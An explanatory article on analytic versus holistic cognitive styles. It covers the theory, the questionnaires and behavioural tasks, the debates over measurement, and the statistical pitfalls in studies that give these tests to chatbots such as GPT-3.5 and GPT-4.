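# Do large language models show holistic or analytic cognitive styles on human psychology tests?

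## What are analytic and holistic thinking, and how are they tested?

Analytic and holistic thinking are cognitive styles, meaning habitual ways of processing information rather than abilities or opinions. Someone with an analytic style attends to an object apart from its context, groups things by category and relies on formal logic. Someone with a holistic style attends to context and relations, explains events by the situation, and expects change and contradiction. Cultural psychologists have reported the analytic style more often in Western samples and the holistic style more often in East Asian ones. Lux, Grover and Teo (2021) write in *Development and Validation of the Holistic Cognition Scale* that everyone can use both styles, but social life reinforces a preference for one.

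Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. Since 2023, researchers have given them the tests for these styles. Some teams found the models holistic, some found them Western, some found that the style changed with the language of the question, and some found no stable style. Most of the models tested came out between 2022 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. To judge between these conflicting findings, it helps to know what the psychologists claimed about people and which answers produce a high score on their tests.

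### The theory

The standard statement of the distinction comes from Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001), in *Culture and Systems of Thought*. They argued that cultures differ in their thought processes, including what people notice, how they explain events and what they accept as a good argument. Psychology had assumed, following the British empiricists and later computing, that all normal adults use the same mental processes and differ only in the input. Most of the paper's evidence compares students from China, Korea and Japan with students in the United States, and "Western" in this literature often means American. The paper warns that North Americans may differ more from East Asians than Europeans do.

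Analytic and holistic thinking differ partly in what people attend to. Masuda and Nisbett showed Japanese and American participants animated underwater scenes and asked what they had seen. Americans usually began with the main fish, while Japanese participants usually began with the background ("there was a lake or pond"). Both groups gave the same number of details about the main fish, but the Japanese made about 70 percent more statements about the background and about twice as many about relations involving its inanimate parts. When a fish later reappeared against the wrong background, Japanese participants had more trouble recognising it, while Americans recognised it just as well. Attending to the whole field therefore makes some tasks harder. East Asian participants also made more errors on the Rod and Frame Test, in which a person has to judge when a rod is vertical while ignoring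 the frame around it.

People explain behaviour by what they attend to. The fundamental attribution error is explaining behaviour by a person's character and overlooking the situation, and Nisbett and colleagues collect evidence that Americans make this error more often than East Asians. In one of these studies, Choi and Nisbett had participants read an essay whose writer had no choice about which side to defend, then guess the writer's real opinion. Some participants first had to write such an essay themselves. Experiencing this pressure led Koreans to draw much weaker conclusions about the writer's opinion, but Americans' conclusions stayed just as strong.

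Holistic thinking also has a drawback. When people believe that many circumstances might matter, almost any outcome seems natural to them afterwards. Choi and Nisbett described a kind, religious student who comes across a man asking for help. Koreans and Americans who did not know the outcome both put the chance of his helping at about 80 percent. When told that he had not helped, Americans were surprised and said they would still have guessed 80 percent, whereas Koreans were not surprised and said they would have guessed about 50 percent.

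The classic study of categorisation is Chiu's from 1972. Chinese and American children saw three pictures, such as a man, a woman and a child, and chose the two that went together. Chinese children tended to pair the woman and the child, because the mother looks after the baby, while American children tended to pair the man and the woman, because both are adults. Later work with adults suggests that this difference is a matter of habit. Koreans used categories less than Americans when generalising from one animal to another, but they relied on a category more once the experimenter named it.

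In logic, the two styles differ when the form of an argument conflicts with everyday knowledge. If all birds have ulnar arteries, it follows equally well that eagles have them and that penguins do. European Americans found the two conclusions equally convincing, while Koreans found the argument more convincing for typical birds, such as eagles, than for atypical ones, such as penguins. When the experimenters drew attention to how typical the examples were, every group showed this effect to the same extent.

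Finally, analytic and holistic thinkers differ in how they treat contradiction and change. When asked about a conflict between mothers and daughters, American students mostly took a side, while Chinese students more often found fault and merit on both. Peng and Nisbett also gave people pairs of research findings that seemed to contradict each other. Americans who read both findings rated the more plausible one higher than did Americans who read it alone. Chinese participants who read both rated them equally plausible, which meant rating the weaker finding higher because it had been contradicted. Nisbett and colleagues acknowledge that neither reaction is easy to defend. According to a summary by Lux and colleagues, analytic thinkers expect present trends to continue gradually, whereas holistic thinkers expect frequent, larger and cyclical change, in which things turn into their opposites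 and back.

### Where the styles might come from

Nisbett and colleagues look for the cause in social life. Ancient China depended on agriculture, much of it rice farming, under a large hierarchical state, and its farmers had to cooperate with their neighbours. Greeks herded, fished and traded, lived in small cities that a dissident could leave by sea, and argued in public. In their theory, people with many role obligations have to pay attention to others and the social field around them. They carry this habit over to the physical world and come to see it as continuous and connected. They therefore understand the world through relations, and practise the mental skills needed to find them. People with fewer obligations can concentrate on an object and their own purposes for it, and they develop categories and rules that predict what it will do. The theory also links social life directly to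 reasoning, since formal logic helps people win debates and looking for a middle way lets them avoid debating at all.

The authors call the historical part speculative, but newer evidence bears on one link in it. After the Second World War, the Chinese government set up two state farms 56 kilometres apart in Ningxia, one suited to rice and the other to wheat, and assigned people to them more or less at random. Talhelm and Dong (2024), in *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, tested 234 of the farmers. Those on the rice farm chose more pairs of the mother-and-baby kind. The effect was small (a correlation of 0.15, compared with 0.44 for age, with older farmers more holistic), and with only one farm of each kind, other differences between the two places are hard to rule out. But the near-random assignment makes it unlikely that the difference arose because cooperative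 people moved to where rice was grown.

The theory includes two further ideas that have their own questionnaires. One is self-construal, which is how far a person sees the self as separate from others (independent) or connected to them (interdependent). Markus and Kitayama proposed in 1991 that people who feel part of a larger context tend to see other objects as part of one too, and Nisbett and colleagues used this idea to explain how society affects attention. In an experiment they cite as support, Kühnen, Hannover and Schubert asked people to think about what they had in common with family and friends. Those people then found it harder to separate a figure from its background than people who had thought about how they differed from family and friends.

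In this literature, dialectical thinking means tolerating contradiction and expecting change. It sometimes resembles Hegel's dialectic, in which thesis and antithesis produce a synthesis, but more often it means accepting the contradiction. Nisbett and colleagues count it as part of holistic thinking, though some later researchers treat holism as part of dialectical thinking.

In studies of chatbots, a score for interdependent self-construal measures something thought to accompany or cause holistic thinking, not the thinking itself.

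### The questionnaires

Three of the instruments consist of statements that a respondent rates for agreement, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

The Analysis-Holism Scale (AHS) is the one that addresses the theory most directly. Choi, Koo and Choi (2007), in *Individual Differences in Analytic Versus Holistic Thinking*, built it from 24 statements and found that Koreans scored higher than Americans. It remains the most widely used measure of holistic thinking, according to *The AHS-R* (2026), which presents a revised version. The statements fall into four groups of six. Şencan (2021), in *The Relationship Between Cultural Thought Styles and Political Ideology*, prints them in English with a scoring key, and these are typical:

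- Attention: "The whole is greater than the sum of its parts."
- Causality: "Everything in the universe is somehow related to each other."
- Contradiction: "It is more desirable to take the middle ground than go to extremes."
- Change: "An individual who is currently honest will stay honest in the future."

Agreement with the statements on attention, causality and contradiction above is holistic. Agreement with the one about honesty is analytic, because the respondent is predicting that things will stay as they are. Researchers therefore reverse the answer to such an item before averaging. On a 7-point scale the rule is

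reversed score = 8 − answer

so that a 7 becomes a 1, a 6 becomes a 2, and a 4 stays where it is. The AHS score is the mean of all 24 numbers after this step, and a higher mean is more holistic.

How many items need reversing turns out to matter a good deal. In the key that Şencan gives, 6 of the original 24 do: five of the six statements about change, one of the six about contradiction, and none about attention or causality. Lux and colleagues list this lopsidedness among the scale's defects. Its effect is easy to work out. Suppose a respondent has no view on any of this and gives the same answer, a, to every statement. The score is then

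(18 × a + 6 × (8 − a)) / 24 = 2 + a/2

which for a steady 6 comes to 5.0. The human average that Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models*, used for comparison is 4.87. So a respondent who politely agrees with everything lands on the holistic side of the average person. Psychologists call such a tendency to agree, whatever the statement, agreement bias. It does leave a trace, if a study reports the four groups separately. The steady 6 gives 6.0 on attention and on causality but only 2.7 on change, a combination that would look very odd in a genuinely holistic thinker.

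The Dialectical Self Scale (DSS) has a narrower focus, how respondents see themselves. People with high scores see themselves as contradictory and changeable. A news item from UC Santa Barbara illustrates this attitude with the example of accepting that a person can be happy and sad at the same time. As with the AHS, the score is the mean of the items after the reverse-scored ones are flipped. The scale has been widely used. *The Dialectical Self Around the World* (2026), a meta-analysis led by the psychologist Julie Spencer-Rodgers, pooled 139 studies with 23,629 people from 28 countries. But someone could believe that the world is full of contradictions and see none in themselves, a belief the AHS would detect but the DSS would miss. *Analytic versus Holistic Cognition* (Choi, Choi and Koo, 2018) also distinguishes what the AHS measures from self-construal and from the dialectical self.

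The Self-Construal Scale (SCS) yields two scores. One is the average for the independent items, such as "I enjoy being unique and different from others in many respects" (SPARQtools), and the other is the average for the interdependent items, such as "I have respect for the authority figures with whom I interact" (UBC Sauder's *Self Construal*). Singelis, in *The Measurement of Independent and Interdependent Self-Construals*, designed the original 24-item version on the view that one person can hold both independent and interdependent images of the self. EdInstruments' *The Self-Construal Scale* describes a version with 15 items of each kind. *Independent and Interdependent Self-Construal Revisited* found the two scores uncorrelated among Koreans and among European Canadians. A respondent can score high on both, and one who tends to agree with every statement will, so a high interdependent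 score shouldn't be read as "Eastern" without checking the independent score.

### Pairs, stories, arguments and circles

Questionnaires depend on what people are willing to say about themselves, so researchers also give people tasks and infer their thinking style from the choices they make.

The best known is the triad task, a descendant of Chiu's pictures. In the example from Talhelm and Dong, a participant sees a rabbit and chooses whether a carrot or a cat goes with it. Rabbit and carrot is a relational pairing: the two things occur or work together, and the choice counts as holistic. Rabbit and cat is a categorical pairing, two things of the same kind, and counts as analytic. Researchers usually mix in filler triads that have nothing to do with the contrast, to disguise the purpose, and leave them out of the score:

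triad score = relational pairs / scored triads

Jin and colleagues' version, for instance, had 20 triads, 10 of which were fillers. A respondent who made 7 relational pairs among the other 10 would score 0.7.

Whether a respondent counts as holistic depends on the comparison group, because Chinese and American students both tend to choose relational pairings more than half the time. In earlier work by Talhelm and others, Chinese students often made about 75 percent relational pairings and American students about 60 percent. The Ningxia farmers made nearly 90 percent, the highest figure the researchers had seen. A respondent at 65 percent therefore makes mostly holistic choices but is closer to the American students than to the Chinese students.

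The format also varies. Talhelm and Dong give people one object and ask which of two others goes with it. Hussain and Mesoudi's *Variation in thinking style*, a test booklet for a study at Durham University, lets people circle any two of the three objects. They can therefore choose a pair that is neither relational nor categorical, such as carrot and cat in the rabbit example, and researchers have to decide whether to include a triad answered this way in the denominator of the score.

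Attribution vignettes test causal explanation. The respondent reads a short account of something a person did and rates several possible causes. The Durham booklet uses the sprinter Ben Johnson, who lost his gold medals after drug tests. One statement, "Johnson took steroids because he is naturally a cheating person," gives a dispositional cause. Another, that steroids were commonly available to athletes, gives a situational one. A simple score is the average rating for situational causes minus the average for dispositional ones. On the usual scale, where higher ratings mean stronger agreement, a positive score leans holistic. In this booklet the scale is reversed, with 1 for strong agreement and 7 for strong disagreement, so a positive score leans analytic.

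Syllogisms with implausible conclusions test how much a person relies on logic rather than belief. For example, "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; therefore penguins can fly" has a false conclusion that follows from its premises, and the respondent must judge only whether it follows. In an experiment by Norenzayan and colleagues, reported by Nisbett and colleagues, Korean and American students judged valid and invalid arguments with plausible and implausible conclusions. The Koreans were more likely to reject valid arguments whose conclusions they found implausible. This belief bias can be measured as a difference in acceptance rates. If a respondent accepts 9 of 10 valid arguments with plausible conclusions and 6 of 10 with implausible ones, the bias is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and a larger figure is more holistic. Unlike the triads, this test has right answers, so a weak reasoner might look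 holistic. Researchers therefore also need to test abstract arguments to separate style from ability. In this experiment, both groups did equally well on the abstract arguments.

Expectation-of-change questions turn the AHS's general statements about change into specific forecasts. The respondent hears about a present state or trend, such as a shop whose sales have risen five years in a row, and estimates how likely it is to reverse. The score is the average estimate over several such stories, and higher scores count as holistic. Prior knowledge also affects the score, because somebody who knows how often shops do badly after five good years will give a number that has little to do with cognitive style.

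Unlike the other scales, the Inclusion of Other in the Self Scale has a single item and no statements. It consists of seven drawings of two circles, labelled "Self" and "Other", which range from separate or barely touching to almost entirely overlapping. Respondents think of a person (in the Durham booklet, the one closest to them) and mark the drawing that best describes the relationship. The drawing's position in the series gives a score from 1 to 7. The total area of each figure is constant, and the overlap increases in equal steps. The scale measures closeness to one particular person. It is connected to holistic thinking only through the interdependent self, so the connection is much looser than that of the triads.

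### Giving the tests to a chatbot

Language models are tested in much the same way as people. The experimenter writes a prompt, the text that the model receives, which contains the instructions, one or more items and the permitted answers. A questionnaire prompt might ask for a single number from 1 to 7, and a triad prompt might ask the model to name two of three words. The experimenter can show the overlapping circles to a model that accepts images, or describe them in words. The answer format matters because a model that must reply with only a number cannot qualify its answer, but if it may write a paragraph, the experimenter has to turn that paragraph into a score.

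The experimenter also has to decide how much of the test to put in one conversation. A chatbot's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so its answer to item 3 can influence its answer to item 4. People's earlier answers can influence their later ones too, but an experimenter can clear a model's earlier answers by starting a new conversation for each item or for each complete run of the test.

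Chance also affects a model's answers. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or number, and the program picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives the answer 5 a probability of 0.60, the answer 6 a probability of 0.30 and the answer 4 a probability of 0.10. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 0.5, the probability of answering 5 rises to about 0.78. At 1.5, it falls to about 0.52, and the other answers become more likely. At 0, the program always picks the most likely answer, so repeated answers are nearly identical.

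Jin and colleagues gave the AHS, the DSS, the SCS and the triads to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model took the tests ten times under each of seven conditions: four temperatures (0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5) and three other sets of prompts. For the questionnaires, the researchers compared the models' average scores with norms, the mean scores of human samples in earlier studies (702 people for the AHS, 158 for the DSS and 382 for the SCS). The triads had no fixed norm, so the researchers used figures from Chinese provinces for comparison.

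Ten people differ in upbringing, mood and opinions, while ten runs of the same model on the same prompt differ only through random sampling, and at temperature 0 they hardly differ at all. Ten runs are therefore not equivalent to a sample of ten people. More runs give a more exact estimate of how the model responds to that prompt, but they don't show how it would respond to another wording.

This matters most when researchers say how large a difference is. The usual measure is an effect size called Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical distance of individual scores from their average:

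d = (average A − average B) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A model with an average AHS score of 5.12 would be 0.25 points above the human norm of 4.87. The standard deviation among the 702 people behind that norm was 0.49, so d would be 0.25 / 0.49, or about 0.5. That is half a standard deviation above the average person, well within the ordinary human range. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of the model's own runs, which might be 0.10, would make the same difference seem enormous, with a d of 2.5. Studies of people normally use a standard deviation pooled from both groups, but when one group is a model, pooling mixes variation between people with variation between runs of the same model.

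Tests of statistical significance have a similar problem. They assess whether chance could easily have produced a difference, and the result depends on the number of observations as well as the size of the difference. Going from ten runs to forty is easy and halves the uncertainty about the model's average. With enough runs, almost any departure from the human norm will be statistically significant, even one too small to notice in conversation.

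## Do these tests measure a single trait in people?

If holistic thinking is a single trait, someone who pairs a rabbit with a carrot should also tend to explain behaviour by the situation and expect trends to reverse. The classic studies compared the average scores of Koreans and Americans, which can't settle whether individuals are consistent across tests.

Na, Grossmann and colleagues tested whether these measures capture a single trait in *Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences* (2010). They gave a large sample ten measures of cognitive style and ten of social orientation, meaning how independent or interdependent people are. Their co-author Gonzalez writes in *If you find a correlation at the cultural level* (2011) that the paper grew out of a puzzling pattern of correlations. The measures distinguished between cultures and between social classes. Within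 a group, however, the ten cognitive measures hardly correlated with one another, and neither did the ten social ones, so a person's result on one test barely predicted their result on another of the same kind. The researchers concluded that a concept can be valid for distinguishing groups without describing how individuals differ.

Later studies also found negligible correlations among the measures. Na, Grossmann and colleagues (2020), in *Culture and personality revisited*, found this in 233 Americans and 433 Japanese from varied backgrounds, even though the two countries differed in the typical ways. In the first study of *Behavioral Profiles in Collectivism in China* (2022), 404 high-school students did six tasks, including triads, an attribution task and the Framed Line Task, in which people redraw a line they have seen inside a frame. The average correlation between tasks was 0.072.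 In the second study, 708 people did four tasks online, and the average was 0.05.

A correlation of 0 means that two scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. To see how little 0.072 is, suppose that someone scores above average on one test and you guess that they are above average on another. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, the chance that you are right is

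1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which comes to about 52 percent when r is 0.072. A coin toss would give 50.

Noisy tests also produce low correlations. Two tests of exactly the same trait have an expected correlation of only √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities. Reliability can be estimated by having people retake a test and correlating their two sets of scores. In the Chinese study, 131 people repeated the tasks after three months, and most of the retest correlations fell between 0.33 and 0.52. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.4 should correlate at about 0.4 if they measure one trait. The observed average was 0.05, and correcting for this much noise raises it only to about 0.13, so noise explains some of the low correlation but not most of it.

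Na and colleagues tested 485 Americans and Canadians twice, a month apart, and found that each person's profile across the measures was fairly stable, so people weren't answering at random. Someone who was holistic about pairs and analytic about causes tended to stay that way. People have lasting habits of thought, but a person's habits don't all fall at the same point on a single scale from analytic to holistic.

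### How groups can differ when individuals are inconsistent

Britons drink more tea and play more cricket than Americans, but British tea drinkers aren't necessarily more likely than other Britons to play cricket. Thinking styles may work the same way. In the invented table below, six people in group A take three tests, each scored from 0 (most analytic) to 10 (most holistic). The six people in group B have the same scores as those in group A, except that each scores one point lower on every test.

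| | Pairing objects | Explaining behaviour | Expecting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A1 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Person A2 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Person A3 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Person A4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Person A5 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Person A6 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Group A average | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Group B average | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Group A is more holistic on all three tests, by a little over half a standard deviation. But within each group, the correlation between any two tests is exactly zero, and nobody scores above their group's average on all three tests or below it on all three.

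Averaging the tests makes the groups even more distinct, because individual differences on the separate tests partly cancel out. If k uncorrelated tests each separate two groups by an effect size of d, their average separates the groups by d × √k. In the table, d rises from 0.58 for a single test to 1.0 for the average of all three, and it would reach 1.8 with ten such tests. A set of tests can therefore distinguish two cultures very well without measuring a single trait.

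One explanation for why people in the same culture pick up different parts of its thinking style is that they may pursue a shared goal in different ways. Wong, Wyer and colleagues, in *Dimensions of Holistic Thinking*, take this explanation from Kitayama, Park and colleagues (2009). To fit in with others, for example, one person goes along with other people's opinions while another cooperates on group projects, so they practise different habits even though both are behaving as their culture encourages.

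Wong and colleagues also argue that "holistic thinking" covers several distinct processes. A person can take in an arrangement as a whole without regard to its parts, relate the parts to their context, or relate the parts to one another. The researchers devised a procedure that could measure and induce these tendencies. Indian, Hong Kong Chinese, North American and British participants differed in how much they used each one. Inducing one kind of thinking affected only the tasks that required it, which is hard to explain if all three are the same trait. It also eliminated the cultural differences on those tasks, so cultures seem to differ in how people think by default rather than in their ability to think in each way.

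### Tests of perception

If people's answers to questionnaires are unreliable, it might help to measure what they notice. Lacko, Prošek and colleagues (2023), in *Analytic and Holistic Cognitive Style as a Set of Independent Manifests*, compared six instruments using 392 Czech participants and two rounds of testing. Besides self-report, the instruments drew on the Rod and Frame Test and two other older kinds of perceptual test:

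- Embedded figures, in which people look for a simple shape hidden in a complicated one.
- Hierarchical figures, such as a large letter made up of many small copies of a different letter.

Lacko and colleagues found that the rod-and-frame methods may be unreliable. They also couldn't rule out a link with intelligence, so a poor score might reflect lower ability rather than a holistic style. The questionnaire's items didn't group together as intended. They recommend the embedded and hierarchical figures, but the results as a whole didn't fit the original theory, and the paper's title describes the style as a set of independent manifestations.

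In *Investigating the Geography of Thought Across Eleven Countries*, Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues (2025) gave three perceptual tasks of the kind they had recommended to 993 university students in Armenia, Australia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Ghana, the Philippines, Slovakia, Taiwan and Türkiye. They estimated each style from both answers and reaction times. The countries differed, but those the theory predicts to be holistic were not consistently more holistic. National individualism, which the theory links only to analytic thinking, was associated with both styles. The researchers also looked for groups of students who strongly favoured one style and made little use of the other, but found none.

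This is good evidence against applying the theory to the whole world. It bears less directly on the original claim, since Taiwan was the only East Asian society in the study and the United States wasn't included. But in *Cultural Variations in Global Versus Local Processing*, Oishi, Jaswal and colleagues did compare Japan with the United States, testing whether people attend first to an overall shape or to its parts. Japanese students were less inclined towards the overall shape than American or Argentine students, and a nationally representative sample of 1,843 Japanese and American adults gave the same result. If seeing the whole first is holistic, the Americans were the more holistic group. A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that taking in a whole shape isn't the same as relating an object to its background, a distinction Wong and colleagues draw, but that would mean giving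 up the idea of a single trait.

### When the same score means different things

Comparing two groups on a questionnaire is only fair if the same score stands for the same amount of the trait in both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. To test for it, they model a person's answer to each statement roughly like this:

expected answer = intercept + loading × trait

A statement's loading is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and its intercept is the expected answer when the trait is zero. Configural invariance, the least demanding level, requires only that the same statements belong together in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. Comparing the groups' averages normally requires scalar invariance for at least most of the statements.

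Suppose an English speaker and a Japanese speaker both have a trait level of 4, and a statement has a loading of 0.8 in both languages. The English wording is easier to agree with, so its intercept is 1.5, while the Japanese one is 1.0. The English speaker's expected answer is 4.7 and the Japanese speaker's is 4.2, although they are equally holistic.

In *Friendships are more group‐oriented in the United Kingdom than in Japan*, Howlett, Baysu and colleagues (2026) gave the Analysis-Holism Scale to more than a thousand young adults, about half in the United Kingdom and half in Japan. They expected the Japanese to score as more holistic, but the British did, averaging 4.90 to the Japanese 4.71, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

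This result doesn't show that British people are more holistic. The scale failed even the configural test, meaning that its statements didn't group together in the same way in the two countries, and Howlett and colleagues warn that the comparison might not be reliable. The Japanese participants were also nearly eight years older on average, and most came from a paid online platform, whereas many of the British participants were students. Agreement bias could also have produced the gap. Because most AHS statements are scored forwards, a general tendency to give answers 0.4 points higher would raise the total score by 0.2, which is about the size of the gap.

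These numbers are also a reason to be cautious about the human norm of 4.87 that Jin and colleagues used for their chatbots. A score of 4.8 would be more holistic than the Japanese average in this study and more analytic than the British one.

Questionnaires about the self have also given awkward results. *Cultural Differences in the Perception of Daily Stress* reports that European Canadian and Japanese students differed in independence but not in interdependence, and suggests that people may interpret items on the Self-Construal Scale differently because of nuances in each language. In *Differences in eye movements for face recognition between Canadian and Chinese participants*, the Chinese participants scored as more individualist and less collectivist than the Canadians, mainly because of a group of items about competition. The Chinese participants may well be competitive, but that doesn't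 make them less attentive to relationships.

### Attempts to repair the questionnaires

Lux and colleagues wrote 55 new statements about attention, causality, contradiction and change for their Holistic Cognition Scale, published in 2021. A panel of 41 management academics and doctoral students in New Zealand rated how well each statement fitted the definition of the concept it was meant to measure. The researchers kept 28 statements for testing on larger samples, and the final scale has 16.

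The most useful change is that the scale has a balanced number of forward- and reverse-scored statements. If half are reversed, a respondent who gives the same answer, a, to everything scores

(8 × a + 8 × (8 − a)) / 16 = 4

whatever a is, so agreeing with everything no longer makes someone look holistic. Lux and colleagues also report better reliability than the AHS and less repetition among the items.

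They still treat analytic and holistic thinking as opposite ends of one dimension, arguing that a person who focuses on a single object can't focus on its context at the same time. Even if that is true at any one moment, a person could often do both at different times, and the study of eleven countries found no group of students who often did one and rarely did the other.

A Turkish-led team revised the old scale instead. *The AHS-R*, published in July 2026, begins with the original's reliability, which is usually measured by Cronbach's alpha. Alpha normally runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when people's answers to a scale's items go together more closely. Researchers generally want at least 0.7, but the four parts of the original AHS had values between 0.56 and 0.71. When the team gave a longer version to 346 Turkish students, answers to the original 24 statements also fitted the intended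 four-part structure poorly.

The team wrote new items and split the old contradiction questions from a new set. The old ones mostly ask whether people prefer a compromise, and someone can like compromise without believing that contradictory things can both be true. Earlier work by Şencan had linked the compromise items, but not the new contradiction items, to social conservatism. The reliabilities in the 346-student sample were:

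| Part of the scale | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|
| Causality | 0.86 |
| Middle way (compromise) | 0.74 |
| Change | 0.69 |
| Contradiction | 0.67 |
| Attention | 0.66 |

After testing the scale on another 631 people, the team dropped all the change items because they were negatively related to the general holistic factor. They also found that the scale worked better with four answer options than with seven.

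Dropping the change items matters because expecting change is central to the theory. Either the theory is wrong about what belongs together or the questions were bad. It is quite plausible that the questions were bad, as all but one of the change items were reverse-worded, and *The AHS-R* notes that such wording often confuses people. Agreement bias would also separate these items from the rest, since it lowers change scores while raising the others. If agreement bias was the cause, the revision removed a symptom but left the bias in the scores, because at most one of the original statements that could remain is reverse-scored.

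The revised scale has a strong general factor, meaning that people who score high on one part tend to score high on the others. This is compatible with the 2010 study's failure to find a single trait, because the scale measures people's stated beliefs about the world, while the 2010 study measured their performance on different tasks. *The AHS-R* also warns against using results about individuals to draw conclusions about cultures.

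### The case for the group differences

Invariance tests arguably demand too much of cross-cultural research. If people in two cultures connect ideas differently, their questionnaire answers will be organised differently too, and a strict test will exclude the differences that the researchers wanted to study. Large samples also make trivial departures from invariance easy to detect. Researchers comparing countries may only need the national averages to correlate with other facts about those countries, even if individual items give odd results.

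That argument has some force, but only if the averages are meaningful. In the comparison between Britain and Japan, they differed in the opposite direction to the prediction, and the scale had failed the least demanding test. Defenders of the theory have a better case with behavioural tasks, which don't require people to describe themselves.

*Culture and Attention* reviews a substantial body of research in which East Asians were more sensitive to context than North Americans. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which northern Italians categorised objects more analytically than southern Italians and were more independent. Varnum (2011), in *Culture Within*, reports that Russians were more holistic than Americans, and working-class participants more holistic than middle-class ones, in how they explained behaviour, directed their attention and reasoned about change. The more holistic groups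 were also less likely to draw themselves larger than other people, and this partly accounted for the cognitive differences. The 2010 study, which Varnum co-wrote, had mostly failed to find this kind of connection between social orientation and thinking style.

Varnum also cites a meta-analysis in which prompting people to think of themselves as interdependent made their thinking more holistic. This supports the theory's claim about causes, but the experiments on eye movements in Canadian and Chinese participants found no significant effect of such prompting.

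The strongest evidence that a way of life can affect behaviour on these tests comes from the two Chinese state farms. In Talhelm and Dong's study, farmers assigned to the rice farm not only differed on the triads but also treated a friend more favourably than a stranger who had behaved in the same way, and were less inclined to draw themselves larger than their family members. The difference was not statistically significant when they drew friends. The three significant differences were small, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.18. Old regional cultures are an unlikely explanation, because more than 99 percent of the farmers came from provinces that mainly grow wheat.

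The rice farm had been short of water since 2000, so each year it rotated about a third of its farmers onto other crops. This also made it possible to test whether the habit depends on what each individual does. The share of a farmer's land under rice that season did not predict their choices on the triads, but which farm they belonged to still did.

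## What do chatbots answer on the questionnaires?

Jin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored above the human average on the Analysis-Holism Scale, and took this as a sign of holistic thinking. The two questionnaires about the self gave mixed results. The table shows each model's average over ten runs, with the gap from the human norm in brackets, in standard deviations of the human sample.

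| Questionnaire | Human norm | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHS | 4.87 | 5.35 (+1.0) | 5.01 (+0.3) |
| DSS | 4.00 | 4.59 (+1.1) | 3.97 (−0.1) |
| SCS, independent | 4.73 | 6.98 (+3.0) | 5.32 (+0.8) |
| SCS, interdependent | 4.81 | 5.85 (+1.4) | 4.95 (+0.2) |

If human AHS scores follow a bell curve, GPT-3.5 scored as more holistic than about 84 percent of people and GPT-4 as more holistic than about 61 percent. GPT-4's distance above the human average is smaller than the gap between British and Japanese participants in Howlett's study, and that gap ran opposite to the theory's prediction. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 is a holistic thinker. The evidence for GPT-3.5 is stronger, although its other scores undercut it.

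Jin and colleagues group the AHS with the triad task, on which both models also leaned holistic, as measures of "cognitive processes". They treat the DSS and the SCS as measures of values, and conclude that ChatGPT leans towards holistic thinking without clearly holding the values that go with it. But the AHS is a questionnaire too. The task is the same whether a model rates its agreement with "Everything in the universe is somehow related to each other" or with "I enjoy being unique and different from others in many respects", so whatever distorts the answers to one probably distorts the answers to the other.

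The researchers label the table as temperature 1, but in their methods they describe the baseline as temperature 0. The label is probably right, because they report that the standard deviation was always zero at temperature 0, and the standard deviations in the table range from 0.05 to 0.19.

### Ten runs of one model

Jin and colleagues report p-values that round to 0.000 for both models' AHS scores. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if chance alone were at work, so this looks like very strong evidence. Oddly, GPT-4 was also exactly 0.14 points above the norm on interdependence, but the p-value there was 0.07.

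There are several ways to test GPT-4's AHS gap, and they give very different answers. One is to divide the gap by the standard error of the ten runs:

t = (5.01 − 4.87) / (0.10 / √10) = 4.4

That is highly significant. A second way is to pool the spread of the runs with that of the 702 people whose scores set the norm, which gives a t of 0.9, far from significant. A third is to treat GPT-4 as one respondent and estimate how unusual its score would be for a person. About 77 percent of people score at least as far from the average as GPT-4 did.

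The first test shows only that GPT-4's long-run average on this exact prompt very likely differs from 4.87. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, accepts that repeated answers in fresh conversations may be independent draws from one model's range of possible answers, but warns that counting them as separate participants inflates the sample size. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this mistake pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of many.

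Survey statisticians have a formula for the damage, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to this kind of testing. If each model answers n times, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same model, then

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. Nobody knows how much models in general differ on the AHS, but if they differ as much as people do, their standard deviation is 0.49. The runs of a single model varied by about 0.10, so ρ would be 0.49² / (0.49² + 0.10²), or 0.96. Ten runs would then have a design effect of 9.6 and count as 1.04 independent respondents, and a thousand runs would also count as 1.04.

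The first test is invalid at temperature 0 because all ten completed questionnaires are identical. The standard error is zero, so any difference, however small, comes out as infinitely significant.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little or a population, with each run drawing a different member. On the second view, ten runs are a sample of ten. But it would be an unusual population, because its members would all come from the same training and their AHS scores would have about a fifth of the spread found among people.

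A better approach, which *GYROval* recommends, is to average a model's repeated answers to each item and then calculate the uncertainty across items instead of runs. Suppose the gap between GPT-4 and people varies from one AHS item to the next with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 24 items, the standard error of the average gap is 1/√24, or about 0.20, which is larger than the 0.14-point gap that Jin and colleagues observed. GPT-4's lead could then easily disappear with a different set of items on the same theme.

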